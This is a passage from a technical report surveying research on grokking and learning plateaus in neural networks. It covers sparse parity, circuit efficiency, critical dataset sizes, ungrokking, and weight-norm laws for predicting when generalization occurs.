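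For weight 1, the label times the bit is x₁·x₂·x₁, which equals x₂ because x₁ squared is 1. Among the 16 active inputs, x₂ is +1 in 11 cases and −1 in 5, so the average over all 32 inputs is 6/32, or 3/16. Weight 2 gets the same value by symmetry. For weight 3, the product is x₁·x₂·x₃, which is +1 in 7 cases and −1 in 9, so the average is −1/16, as it is for weights 4 and 5. The gradient is therefore three times as large on the relevant bits as on the others, with the opposite sign. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the two relevant weights to about 1.19 and lowers the other three to about 0.94.

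Accuracy is exactly 50% before and after the step, because the neuron is still active on the same 16 inputs, half of which have the label +1. A single neuron of this kind cannot compute parity, but its first gradient is enough to identify the hidden bits.

The same reasoning works for any n and k. On a relevant bit, the gradient measures how strongly the neuron's on-off switch correlates with the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. On an irrelevant bit, it measures the correlation with a product of k + 1 bits. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients because a function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits, much as a function of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. A neuron that switches on by majority vote correlates more strongly with products of a few bits than with products of more bits. The Fourier gap is the margin by which all the coefficients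 for relevant bits exceed all those for irrelevant bits in absolute value.

The gap shrinks quickly as k grows. For 51 bits and the same all-ones neuron, the gradient on a relevant bit is about 0.056 when two bits are hidden and about 0.0011, or 49 times smaller, when four are. The error of an average over N examples shrinks only as 1/√N, so detecting the smaller gradient takes about 49², or 2,400, times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1). On this account, training during the plateau accumulates small, consistent pushes on the right weights that are hidden by the noise in each batch.

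The theory also predicts that some recipes will fail. A majority vote has zero correlation with any product of an even number of bits, so when k is odd the signal on the relevant bits vanishes. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the neuron's sum restores the signal. Some of the networks without a bias did fail on odd k.

The proof covers only two-layer ReLU networks with an even k, starting weights of +1 or −1, and batches of roughly n^k examples, which are large enough that the right bits stand out after a single step. Most of the interesting runs used small batches, where the signal has to build up over many steps as the weights and gradients change. To connect the proof to these runs, the team computed exact gaps for random starting weights on 15 bits by going through all 32,768 inputs, and often found gaps about as large as the majority vote's. In a sine-wave neuron, the gap grew during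 training, which their theory doesn't explain.

### Why the curve stays flat so long

Barak and colleagues could follow the whole course of training exactly in a simplified network. It divides the input into k equal blocks, with one hidden bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums together. If the gradient is exact and the steps are infinitely small, the weights on irrelevant bits never change. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all of them start at 1 they remain equal, and their common value v follows

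dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For three hidden bits the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and goes to infinity at t = 1. It affects accuracy only when it is large enough relative to the noise from the irrelevant bits in its block, which is about the square root of the block's size. With 1,001 bits per block the noise is about 32, and v has to reach about 10 before the error falls below 49%, which happens after 90% of the training time. With 100,001 bits per block, it happens after about 99%.

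This is a special case of their plateau theorem. For k of at least 3, the network spends at least a 1 − O(m^(1−k/2)) share of the time before convergence with an error of 49% or more, where m is the number of bits in a block. This share approaches 100% as the blocks grow. The theorem assumes that the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, which holds for half of all random starts.

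The same equation also gives the time left until convergence, which is 1/v with three hidden bits. An observer who knew the equation and could locate a relevant weight could therefore calculate at any moment how much longer the plateau would last. This forecast works only for a network with no practical use, trained on gradients without noise.

### Weight movement

For ordinary networks the team proposed a cruder measure, the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value:

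ρ(t) = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

The argument for this measure compares weights to random walkers. A weight on an irrelevant bit has little or no consistent push, so the noise in the batches typically moves it a distance proportional to √t. A weight on a relevant bit drifts steadily and moves a distance proportional to t. The drift is much smaller than the noise at first but eventually overtakes it, and from then on the largest weight movement grows faster than it could from noise alone.

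In the experiments, ρ rose throughout the plateau and looked clearly different when the team trained on pure noise. Accuracy improved only once the relevant weights exceeded all the irrelevant ones.

The measure needs no test data, no fully trained network and no knowledge of which bits are hidden, so it requires much less prior knowledge of the solution than restricted loss does. The Fourier gap itself is less practical, because calculating it exactly required going through every possible input and knowing the hidden bits.

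A rising ρ cannot yet serve as a warning, because Barak and colleagues set no threshold for it, report no lead times, and say they did not try to characterize how it behaves over time. Training on noise is a useful control for false alarms, but it covers only one kind of failure. Many of their runs failed to learn parity at all, and they do not report how ρ changed in those runs.

### From a plateau to grokking

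Accuracy in the online runs plateaus and then jumps, but this is not grokking as this report defines it. Every batch is new, so there is nothing to memorize, and training and test accuracy both stay at chance before both rise.

Grokking proper appears when the network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on training sets of different sizes and found the usual pattern of grokking only at intermediate sizes. More weight decay let the network succeed with fewer examples, but too much kept it from learning at all.

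Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this regime with 40 bits, three of them hidden, and 1,000 training examples. They repeatedly removed the neurons with the smallest weights to find the fewest that could reproduce the network's predictions. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the 1,000 neurons. Afterwards, 6 neurons were enough in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two. This count is attractive as a signal because it requires only training data, but it dropped at the same time as the test loss and so gave practically no lead time. The surviving neurons started growing slightly earlier, but Merrill and colleagues could identify them only from the finished network.

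Luck in the starting weights matters again when training data is limited. Edelman and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of network width and training-set size, and found that wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. They attribute this to the Fourier gap, which depends on a neuron's starting weights and determines how much data the neuron needs to find the hidden bits. A wide network is more likely to contain a neuron with favorable starting weights. This qualifies the earlier finding, from runs with unlimited data, that extra width brings little speedup.

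A delay is also far from guaranteed. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) screened 508 sparse-parity runs and found only 24 with a long plateau followed by a single clean jump. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 15 runs with no delay.

Lin and Wang also tested measures of this type on a related task, deciding whether two integers between 0 and 47 are both even or both odd. The total distance the weights had moved leveled off early in training and stayed nearly flat for the rest of the plateau. The signature of the correct rule in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the test loss began to fall. A version of restricted loss gave about 50 epochs' warning on plateaus that lasted thousands of epochs.

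This is weaker evidence against Barak and colleagues than it first appears. Lin and Wang measured the movement of all the weights together, whereas ρ tracks only the weight that has moved furthest. Their task also has no irrelevant bits for a relevant one to stand out from, and they used only four runs. Still, the result points to a problem with using weight movement as a progress measure for grokking. A network has to move its weights a long way to memorize its training set, and that movement can hide the small drift towards the rule.

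An earlier signal came from briefly raising or lowering the weight decay in copies of the run. About 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, the size of the change began to determine how much sooner or later each copy generalized. But measuring this requires training the copies until they generalize, so it cannot serve as a live warning.

### Forecasting parity learning times

Since 2022, theorists have tried to determine how long networks should take to learn sparse parity. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports the field's conjecture that ordinary networks of limited size need at least on the order of n^(k−1) online steps. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of gradient descent that uses just the signs of the gradients needs only about that many examples.

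Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, add the network's width to the calculation. They count how many independent directions it takes to approximate the responses of all the neurons at the start, since two neurons that respond almost identically contribute little more than one. They call this number the effective width, R. Their result is that the hidden bits become detectable after N examples, where

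N × R ≈ n^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. With three hidden bits, doubling n therefore quadruples the number of examples needed at a given effective width, and doubling the effective width halves it. Their experiments support the predicted dependence on n. The formula applies to an idealized learner, however, and they find that real training departs from it in both optimization and generalization.

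Laws like these can help someone who has already trained networks on smaller versions of the same problem. They are much less useful for a single new run, because their constants are unknown and the bounds are loose. Edelman and colleagues prove that training cannot have learned anything about the hidden bits while the number of weights times the number of steps, adjusted for gradient precision and the chance of success, is below half the number of possible subsets. With 50 bits and three hidden ones, half the subsets is 9,800. A network with 100 neurons has about 5,200 weights, so by the second step the bound no longer rules out learning.

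The laws also depend on the training recipe. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) shows that if each training example is a slightly altered copy of the one before, and the loss makes use of that, a two-layer network can learn any k-parity in a number of steps proportional to n, so the exponent no longer grows with k. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) modifies the optimizer to avoid the long plateau that ordinary gradient descent goes through on parity problems with 50 to 400 bits. Barak and colleagues also found that wide networks with polynomial neurons have no plateau and that their error falls steadily from the start. In all these cases the hidden bits are as hard to guess as before, but a forecast based on the standard recipe would be badly wrong.

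Theory has had more success at predicting whether a network can learn parity at all. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that above a certain number of relevant bits, gradient descent with slight noise learns nothing useful in a network with one hidden layer, because the Fourier coefficients of threshold functions decay so fast. For sparse parity, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) predicts how many training examples a network needs before its test error drops, at a given level of noise in training. The refined version of the model closely matches where and how sharply the error drops in trained networks, including a range in which moderate noise lowers the number of examples needed.

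## Memorizing and generalizing circuits: predicting whether the jump comes

Theorists can sometimes prove before training that a network cannot learn parity. The comparable question for grokking is whether the network will ever replace its memorized answers with the general rule. Nanda and colleagues suggested that this depends on how large the weights must be for each solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) developed this idea into a theory that makes predictions from the size of the training set, before training begins.

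### Circuit efficiency

A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. After a network answers every training example correctly, the training loss can still fall if all the logits grow in proportion, because the right answer's lead over its rivals grows too. With 113 possible answers, a lead of 5 over every rival gives the right answer a probability of 57%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.5%. Larger logits usually require larger weights, however, and weight decay shrinks the weights. When the push toward larger logits balances weight decay, the more efficient circuit ends up stronger.

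In a network with both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, training can therefore strengthen the more efficient one and let the other shrink. According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough to produce grokking:

1. The network can form both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

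The team checked this in a simulation with no real network, where two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answer on training examples, but the memorizing table gives a confident wrong answer on test examples. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the logits. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and the gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a strength that starts small grows slowly.

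A table of strength w has a weight norm of w^(1/κ) × P, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ is 1.2. For a given total strength, the penalty is smallest when each strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which here is P^(−3). If the memorizing table has twice the norm of the generalizing one, the generalizing table should end up eight times as strong. The team then changed one condition at a time:

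| | Norm at strength 1 (generalizing, memorizing) | Starting value (generalizing, memorizing) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | falls late |
| Generalizing table less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | falls with the training loss |

In the run that grokked, the generalizing table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. The simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient, but not that real networks meet them. Its tables also contain the test answers from the start, so it cannot explain why a real generalizing circuit forms slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question.

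### A critical number of examples

The theory makes predictions because the two circuits respond differently to more data. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every added example, which takes more weight. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer for the new example, so it doesn't need to change. Memorizing therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalizing stays equally efficient.

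With only a handful of examples, memorizing them should be more efficient than learning the rule. The two are equally efficient at some larger, critical dataset size. If the dataset is well above that size, weight decay should eventually favor the rule, and the network should grok. A network trained on far fewer examples than the critical size should go on memorizing however long training lasts.

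To test the argument, the team trained networks on addition modulo 113 that contained only one kind of circuit. They made pure memorizers by giving the training pairs random answers, which left no rule to learn. They made pure generalizers by training on large datasets and keeping only the networks in which waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorizers needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, but the generalizers did not. Efficiency also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, perhaps because they had settled on different key frequencies.

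The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Stronger decay penalizes both circuits and may change how long grokking takes, but it doesn't change which one it penalizes less. This seems to contradict Power and colleagues, who found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed. But they trained their networks for a limited number of steps, so a recipe that only sped up grokking would also have seemed to need less data.

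### Ungrokking

If efficiency decides the outcome, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorizing if training continued on a dataset smaller than the critical size. They called this ungrokking. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, but here the researchers only remove examples.

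They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, using seven subset sizes and ten random seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero on the smallest subsets and settled at about 70% with roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs. Final test accuracy changed sharply as subset size varied, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also found ungrokking in other modular and permutation tasks, and in most of them weight decay again made no difference to the threshold.

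In these runs, the critical size for addition modulo 113 was around 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6% to 8% of the table. The results are good evidence for the theory, since it implies both the sharp threshold and its independence from weight decay, and nobody had reported ungrokking before. Still, the same team made the predictions, ran the tests and published both together, so the predictions are weaker evidence than the publicly recorded forecasts that Howe recommends.

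### Semi-grokking and a threshold that moves

Near the critical size, the theory allows two outcomes. Training might strengthen only one of the circuits, in which case the network either groks or doesn't. Or it might keep a mixture of both, and test accuracy should then rise late but stop partway, an outcome the team called semi-grokking. Because the theory allows either outcome, finding semi-grokking supports it less than finding ungrokking does.

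Semi-grokking was hard to produce. The team trained 200 networks from random starting weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with clear semi-grokking. One example settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. A run with 1,532 pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The team suspects that training had produced a more efficient generalizing circuit. They also expect that many of the networks that stopped partway would have generalized fully with more training.

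Networks trained from scratch needed much more data than the ungrokking results implied. One reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the task, the two numbers should agree. Varma and colleagues conclude that critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. In every small-dataset run they checked, training from scratch missed a better solution, since starting from a network that had already learned the rule led to a lower training loss.

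The threshold therefore depends on the network's history. At 1,200 pairs, a network that already computes the rule will probably keep most of its accuracy, but a new network may not find the rule in a practical amount of time. Using the ungrokking threshold to predict grokking from scratch would produce false alarms.

The theory also doesn't cover grokking without weight decay, such as the division run of Power and colleagues. The authors suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent itself may have a weaker effect of the same kind. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay is reduced but doesn't disappear.

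### An earlier threshold based on information

A year earlier, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had derived a critical training-set size from a different argument. They asked whether the training examples contain enough information to determine a good representation of the numbers. Their simplified network assigns each number a vector, adds the two vectors of a pair, and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer.

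Suppose the numbers are 0 to 3 and the training set contains 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 1 + 2. The pairs 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer. If the decoder gives different answers to different inputs, the vectors must satisfy E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, so 1 lies midway between 0 and 2. Likewise, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 place 2 midway between 1 and 3. All four numbers are therefore equally spaced on a line, which makes E₀ + E₃ equal to E₁ + E₂. The network has learned the answer to 1 + 2, so it also gets 0 + 3 right without seeing it in training. Without 2 + 2 in the training set, nothing determines the position of 3, and the network can only guess the answer to 0 + 3.

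One can use linear algebra to check whether a training set determines the line, without training a network. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which gives 55 pairs, the probability that a random training set determines the line rises steeply when the set contains around 40% of the pairs, or 22. Trained networks began to form the line reliably at about the same fraction.

The theory also roughly predicts how many steps generalization takes. It models the vectors as moving gradually to satisfy all the equations. The slowest part of that movement has a rate λ₃, which depends on the training pairs, and the predicted number of steps is proportional to 1/(λ₃η), where η is the learning rate of the vectors. In real networks, the number of steps followed this trend only approximately, since the theory leaves out the decoder. It also assumes that vectors with different sums always produce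 different answers, which is false for a decoder that divides the plane into slices, as in the Pizza algorithm.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network trained on fewer examples than their critical size lacks the information to find the rule. Varma and colleagues argue that a network below their critical size may have that information, but memorizing produces the same outputs with smaller weights. They point out that the information argument does not explain semi-grokking. It also does not obviously predict ungrokking, because a network that already has the right representation can keep it when examples are removed.

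Liu and colleagues also varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and measured when training and test accuracy reached 90%. They named the four resulting regions comprehension (the network generalizes promptly), grokking (it generalizes late), memorization (it fits only the training data) and confusion (it doesn't even fit those). Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization, so they regarded it as a symptom of poorly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, a high dropout rate shortened the time to generalization to under 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay.

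Such a map can predict a new run's outcome only after someone has trained networks across the whole grid on that task. The delay also disappears when training data are plentiful, so the critical size is only the lower end of the range in which grokking occurs.

### Rules with exceptions

Both theories assume that a single rule explains every training example, so a network that has learned the rule no longer needs memorized answers. But real data contain exceptions. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went", so a language model that has learned the rule still has to memorize the exceptions.

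*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a simple version of this problem exactly. Each input is a list of random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label, +1 or −1, follows a hidden rule, which is the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. With probability ε, the label is random, and the learner has to store it as a fact. The training data don't mark which labels are random. The paper measures two errors, one for the rule on new inputs and one for the facts in the training set.

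A learner that can only compute weighted sums cannot do well on both. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong. The analysis also covers kernel methods, which predict a label from a new input's similarity to the training examples and correspond to very wide networks whose first layer stays fixed. Two numbers describe the kernel's behavior. One, μ₁, measures the part of the similarity that helps with the rule, and the other, μ⋆, measures the part that allows the learner to store facts. For learners trained with squared error, the best balance is

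μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1).

The ratio is 1.32 without facts, 1.03 if 10% of the labels are facts and 0.83 if 20% are. At this ratio, a learner with almost no penalty on its weights recalls every fact and reaches the lowest rule error possible for this method. In one case with 10% facts, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner. If μ₁ is relatively larger, the learner needs a penalty to reach the same rule error and forgets some of the facts. If μ₁ is relatively smaller, the learner recalls the facts but is worse at the rule.

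This complicates the idea that weight decay moves a network from memorizing to generalizing. Here weight decay can improve the learned rule but make the learner lose facts it should keep, and a suitable learner needs no weight decay. The same was true of an image task in which cats and dogs had correct labels and 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. A four-layer network trained without weight decay recalled every car's label at the setting that gave its lowest error on new cats and dogs. The experiment does not explain how training produced this result.

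The model describes the learner only after training, so it cannot predict a delay. Its kernel learners also show no jump as the dataset grows. For large training sets, their rule error falls gradually, halving each time the number of examples quadruples.

Training examples that break a rule can also hide the fact that a network has learned it. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic with wrong answers for many of the training pairs. The networks formed the generalizing structure internally, but fitting the wrong answers suppressed its effect on their outputs. Low test accuracy in such a network would not show that the generalizing circuit was missing.

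### A forecast without a date

The critical size can indicate whether a network will eventually grok, and whether a network that has grokked will lose the rule on a smaller dataset, but not when. The network of Nanda and colleagues, which had nearly the same design, needed around 10,000 epochs with about 3,830 pairs. The run with 1,532 pairs needed 18 million epochs, 1,800 times as long, although the theory gives the same forecast for both. The wait grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues leave the reason open.

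The theory does help interpret runs that have not jumped, such as those of Nanda and colleagues with 10% and 20% of the pairs. The 20% set contains about 2,550 pairs, well above both estimates of the threshold, so those networks probably needed only more training. The 10% set contains about 1,280 pairs, which lies between the ungrokking threshold and the sizes at which networks trained from scratch began to generalize. Nobody can tell from the theory alone whether those networks would ever have grokked.

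Both ways of finding the threshold need a network that has already learned the task. Ungrokking starts with a network trained on every example, and measuring efficiency requires separating the generalizing circuit from the memorizing one. An ability that no network has learned has no generalizing circuit to measure, so all that is known is the general tendency for memorizing to become less efficient as the data grows. Even that tendency may not produce a jump in a large model. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp jump requires a gap between two distinct groups of circuits, but they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds.

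One run in their appendix gives some evidence about timing. The team split the logits into waves and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. The waves' contribution to the right answer overtook the remainder's by about step 1,500, and the test loss began to fall around step 3,500. The split tends to overstate the generalizing circuit, and they chose the run at random from many without reporting the lead time in the others. The weight norm, which can be computed without knowing about the waves, had peaked by step 200, more than 3,000 steps before the test loss began to fall.

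## Weight norm: predicting when the jump comes

The weight norm might predict when the jump will come, which the critical dataset size cannot do. It can be computed at any step from the weights alone, and in a typical grokking run it rises while the network memorizes and then falls. If we know how fast weight decay lowers the norm and at what norm networks generalize, we can calculate the step at which the jump will come. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, who had also worked on the information-based threshold, developed this idea in *Omnigrok* (2022).

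### A shell of generalizing networks

The team first trained networks at a range of fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the losses. The training loss forms an L-shaped curve when plotted against the norm, high at small norms and close to zero at larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a middle norm, w_c. Networks that generalize therefore lie in a shell around the origin of weight space, while many networks outside the shell fit the training data but fail on new inputs.

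A network that starts far outside the shell soon finds a nearby solution that fits its training examples. The gradient then almost vanishes, and only weight decay keeps moving the weights, pulling them inwards:

w(t) ≈ w₀ · e^(−γt), which reaches w_c at t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Here w₀ is the starting norm, γ is the strength of weight decay, and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a network that has to halve its norm needs about 690 steps. At a weight decay of 0.1 it needs about 6,900, and without weight decay its norm never halves.

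A small network trained to imitate another network matched the formula. When its starting weights were doubled, it failed to generalize without weight decay, grokked with a little, and generalized quickly with a lot. The number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay. When its starting weights were halved, it generalized quickly at every weight decay setting.

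The team also produced grokking on ordinary data. They trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, instead of the usual 60,000, and enlarged its starting weights. It fitted the images quickly but generalized much later. A network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 movie reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though without a sharp jump. In a third task, predicting a property of molecules, the test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000. That run had no weight decay, so something else must have moved the network towards a generalizing solution, and the formula can't be used to predict how fast it moved.

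Conversely, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark almost eliminated grokking on addition modulo 113 by starting a transformer at 0.8 times its usual weight norm and holding the norm there. They suggest that standard initial weights are small enough for images but too large for arithmetic, where a network with a good representation of the numbers needs much smaller weights than one with a random representation.

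On modular addition, the inverse relation between weight decay and time held over roughly a hundredfold range, although some random seeds were consistently slower than others. On the digits, it held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1, and networks with weaker settings generalized sooner than the formula predicted. The formula thus describes well how the wait scales in one setup, but predicting when the jump comes also requires knowing w_c, which the team found by training networks at many norms and looking at their test losses.

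### A forecast at the moment of memorization

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tries to avoid this requirement. Its forecaster waits until training accuracy reaches 99%, records the squared norm, and fits a decaying curve to the next 50 to 100 steps. The curve supplies the rate of decline and the floor it is heading for, and the predicted delay is

delay ≈ ln(squared norm at memorization / squared norm at the floor) / rate

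The forecaster needs no test data and makes its prediction near the start of the delay. On 60 runs of addition modulo 97 that differed only in their random seeds, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the predicted delays were too long.

That looks less useful when compared with a simpler method. The delays in these runs had a standard deviation of about 19% across seeds. If they are roughly normally distributed, always predicting the average delay from earlier runs would have been off by only about 15% on average. Correcting the forecaster's bias would help, but that correction would also have to come from earlier runs.

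The theory's errors are larger under different training settings. At a weight decay of 2, the average norm was no higher at memorization than at the end, so there should be no delayed jump under the theory. Three of the ten runs grokked anyway, after more than 40,000 steps on average. The delay should also grow in inverse proportion to the learning rate for a fixed ratio of norms. When the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of 20, the onset moved from about step 840 to about step 100,000, a factor of 120.

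### Clamping the norm

Neither study shows whether the falling norm causes the jump. Varma and colleagues' theory allows the reverse, in which the network first finds an efficient generalizing circuit and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming its answers. Testing this requires controlling the norm directly.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a study that shares several authors with the forecaster, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer and no attention on modular addition. They defined the onset of grokking as 90% test accuracy. In ordinary runs modulo 59, the weight norm at the onset was nearly constant, at 56.4 when the network trained on 30% of the pairs, 54.8 at 40% and 55.7 at 65%, a spread of 1% to 2%. At a weight decay of 3, it stayed within 1% of 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to grok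 changed sevenfold.

This looks like a threshold that the norm has to cross. To test this, once a network had memorized its training pairs, the team rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual onset value. Each condition had 16 runs, with the same 16 starting points and data splits across conditions. The table gives the median onset step at the lowest and highest learning rates.

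| Held norm, relative to the usual onset value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at whatever norm the team chose, so the usual onset value is not a gate. The norm does set the pace, however. Writing ρ for the held norm relative to the usual onset value, the median onset followed

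onset step ∝ e^(αρ), with α about 7.5.

Holding the norm 15% higher should therefore multiply the wait by e^(7.5 × 0.15), or 3.1. In the table, the wait at the lower learning rate rises from 4,077 to 13,426 steps, a factor of 3.3. Lowering the norm by 15% should cut the wait to about a third, and the measured ratio is 0.37.

Several controls support a causal reading. Networks rescaled after every step to exactly their usual norm grokked at about the usual time, which suggests that rescaling itself did not slow them. Rescaling only once changed the onset by no more than about 15%, because training soon undid it. Starting with smaller weights also had no lasting effect here, which qualifies the advice from *Omnigrok*, where the successful intervention combined a small start with a fixed norm. The long delays at high norms could not be a side effect of weight decay, because no weight decay setting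 in ordinary runs produced those states.

The evidence that low norms shorten the delay is weaker. Ordinary runs with stronger weight decay reached the same combinations of low norm and early onset, so Truong and colleagues do not claim a separate effect in that direction.

The clamp experiments also showed that a network that has not grokked may only need more training. At ρ = 1.30, no run modulo 59 generalized within 20,000 steps at the standard learning rate, and the team had earlier taken this as evidence that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, most of the 16 runs generalized, and when the team repeated the experiment with even more steps, all of them did.

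### Limits of the delay law

The team repeated the experiment on four other moduli, 41, 53, 59 and 71, measuring the norm in units of each modulus's usual onset norm. Separate fits gave exponents of 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07, respectively. A single exponent of 7.5 fits all four well, although the steady decline could continue at larger moduli.

At high norms the exponential overestimates the wait. In a finer sweep modulo 59, it held up to ρ = 1.25, but at 1.30 the measured wait was about 0.7 times the prediction. For modulus 41, the ratio at 1.30 was 0.39. There is also a lower limit. Networks trained on addition modulo 31 and then kept at 0.85 of their usual onset norm memorized the training pairs but did not grok within the budget. The team left this modulus out of the fit.

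In a one-layer attention model, the exponent α was about 15.5, compared with 7.5 in the simpler network, so the same 15% increase in the norm should make the wait ten times as long. The median wait rose from 6,608 to 73,966 steps, a factor of 11. The law had the same form in both networks, but a forecast using the simpler network's exponent would have been about 20,000 steps.

Layer normalization weakens weight norm as a predictor even more. This component, common in large transformers, rescales the activity inside a network to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves its output almost unchanged. With layer normalization in the attention model, the total norm at the onset of grokking varied by 15% to 17% when the amount of training data changed. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last normalization and still affects the size of the logits, varied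 by only 3% to 5%. Yet holding that matrix's norm high delayed grokking by no more than a factor of about two, and doing the same with other groups of weights had comparable effects, so no single norm controlled the timing.

On sparse parity, weight decay again determined the norm at the onset, and the learning rate barely affected it. But this norm also shifted with the amount of training data, and holding it high only had the same effect as weaker weight decay. The team suspects, but did not test, that parity has many solutions at different norms, while the solutions for modular addition cluster around one scale.

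### Grokking while the norm rises

A network can grok while its weight norm rises, so a falling norm is not necessary. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) demonstrated this on handwritten digits. It used the small training set and enlarged starting weights of the earlier experiment, but subtracted a tiny multiple of the squared norm from the loss, which rewards the network for growing its weights. Weight decay stayed at 0.01. With the reward tuned by hand, test accuracy still rose late while the norm kept growing.

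He proposed three other measures:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron activations below a small threshold. It leveled off just before the network began to generalize.
- Absolute weight entropy is the sum of −|w| log|w| over the weights in a layer. It stayed flat during memorization and dropped sharply with generalization.
- Approximate local circuit complexity is the change in the network's output probabilities after the experimenter deletes a random 10% of a layer's weights. Golechha expects it to fall as the network comes to rely on more robust features.

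Golechha's counterexample is stronger than his replacement measures. One run is enough to show that grokking does not require a falling norm. But he gives no lead times for the new measures, and a drop that comes with generalization is little use as a warning. The entropy measure also depends on the size of the weights. Because −|w| log|w| peaks at |w| = 0.37, scaling all the weights up or down by the same factor can lower the total. The only run he shows without a delay in generalization used dropout, so he doesn't show how the measures behave in a network that keeps memorizing. He also tracked the measures on movie reviews, but there the norm fell as usual.

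*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) gives a more general reason why the norm can rise as a model generalizes. Weight decay favors solutions with a small sum of squares, but the rule behind the data may be simple in another sense. Suppose two unknown numbers satisfy x + 2y = 2, and the true answer is x = 0, y = 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is x = 0.4, y = 0.8, but the true answer has the smallest sum of absolute values. A learner that moves from the wrong answer to the right one therefore raises its Euclidean norm from 0.89 to 1.

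The same happens in larger problems. When the team penalized the sum of absolute values to recover lists of numbers that were mostly zero, training fit the measurements long before it recovered the list. Weight decay alone produced an abrupt change in the test error but not the right answer. On addition modulo 97, penalizing the sum of absolute values or the nuclear norm (which favors matrices built from few independent patterns) produced grokking just as weight decay does. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary norm grew while the network generalized.

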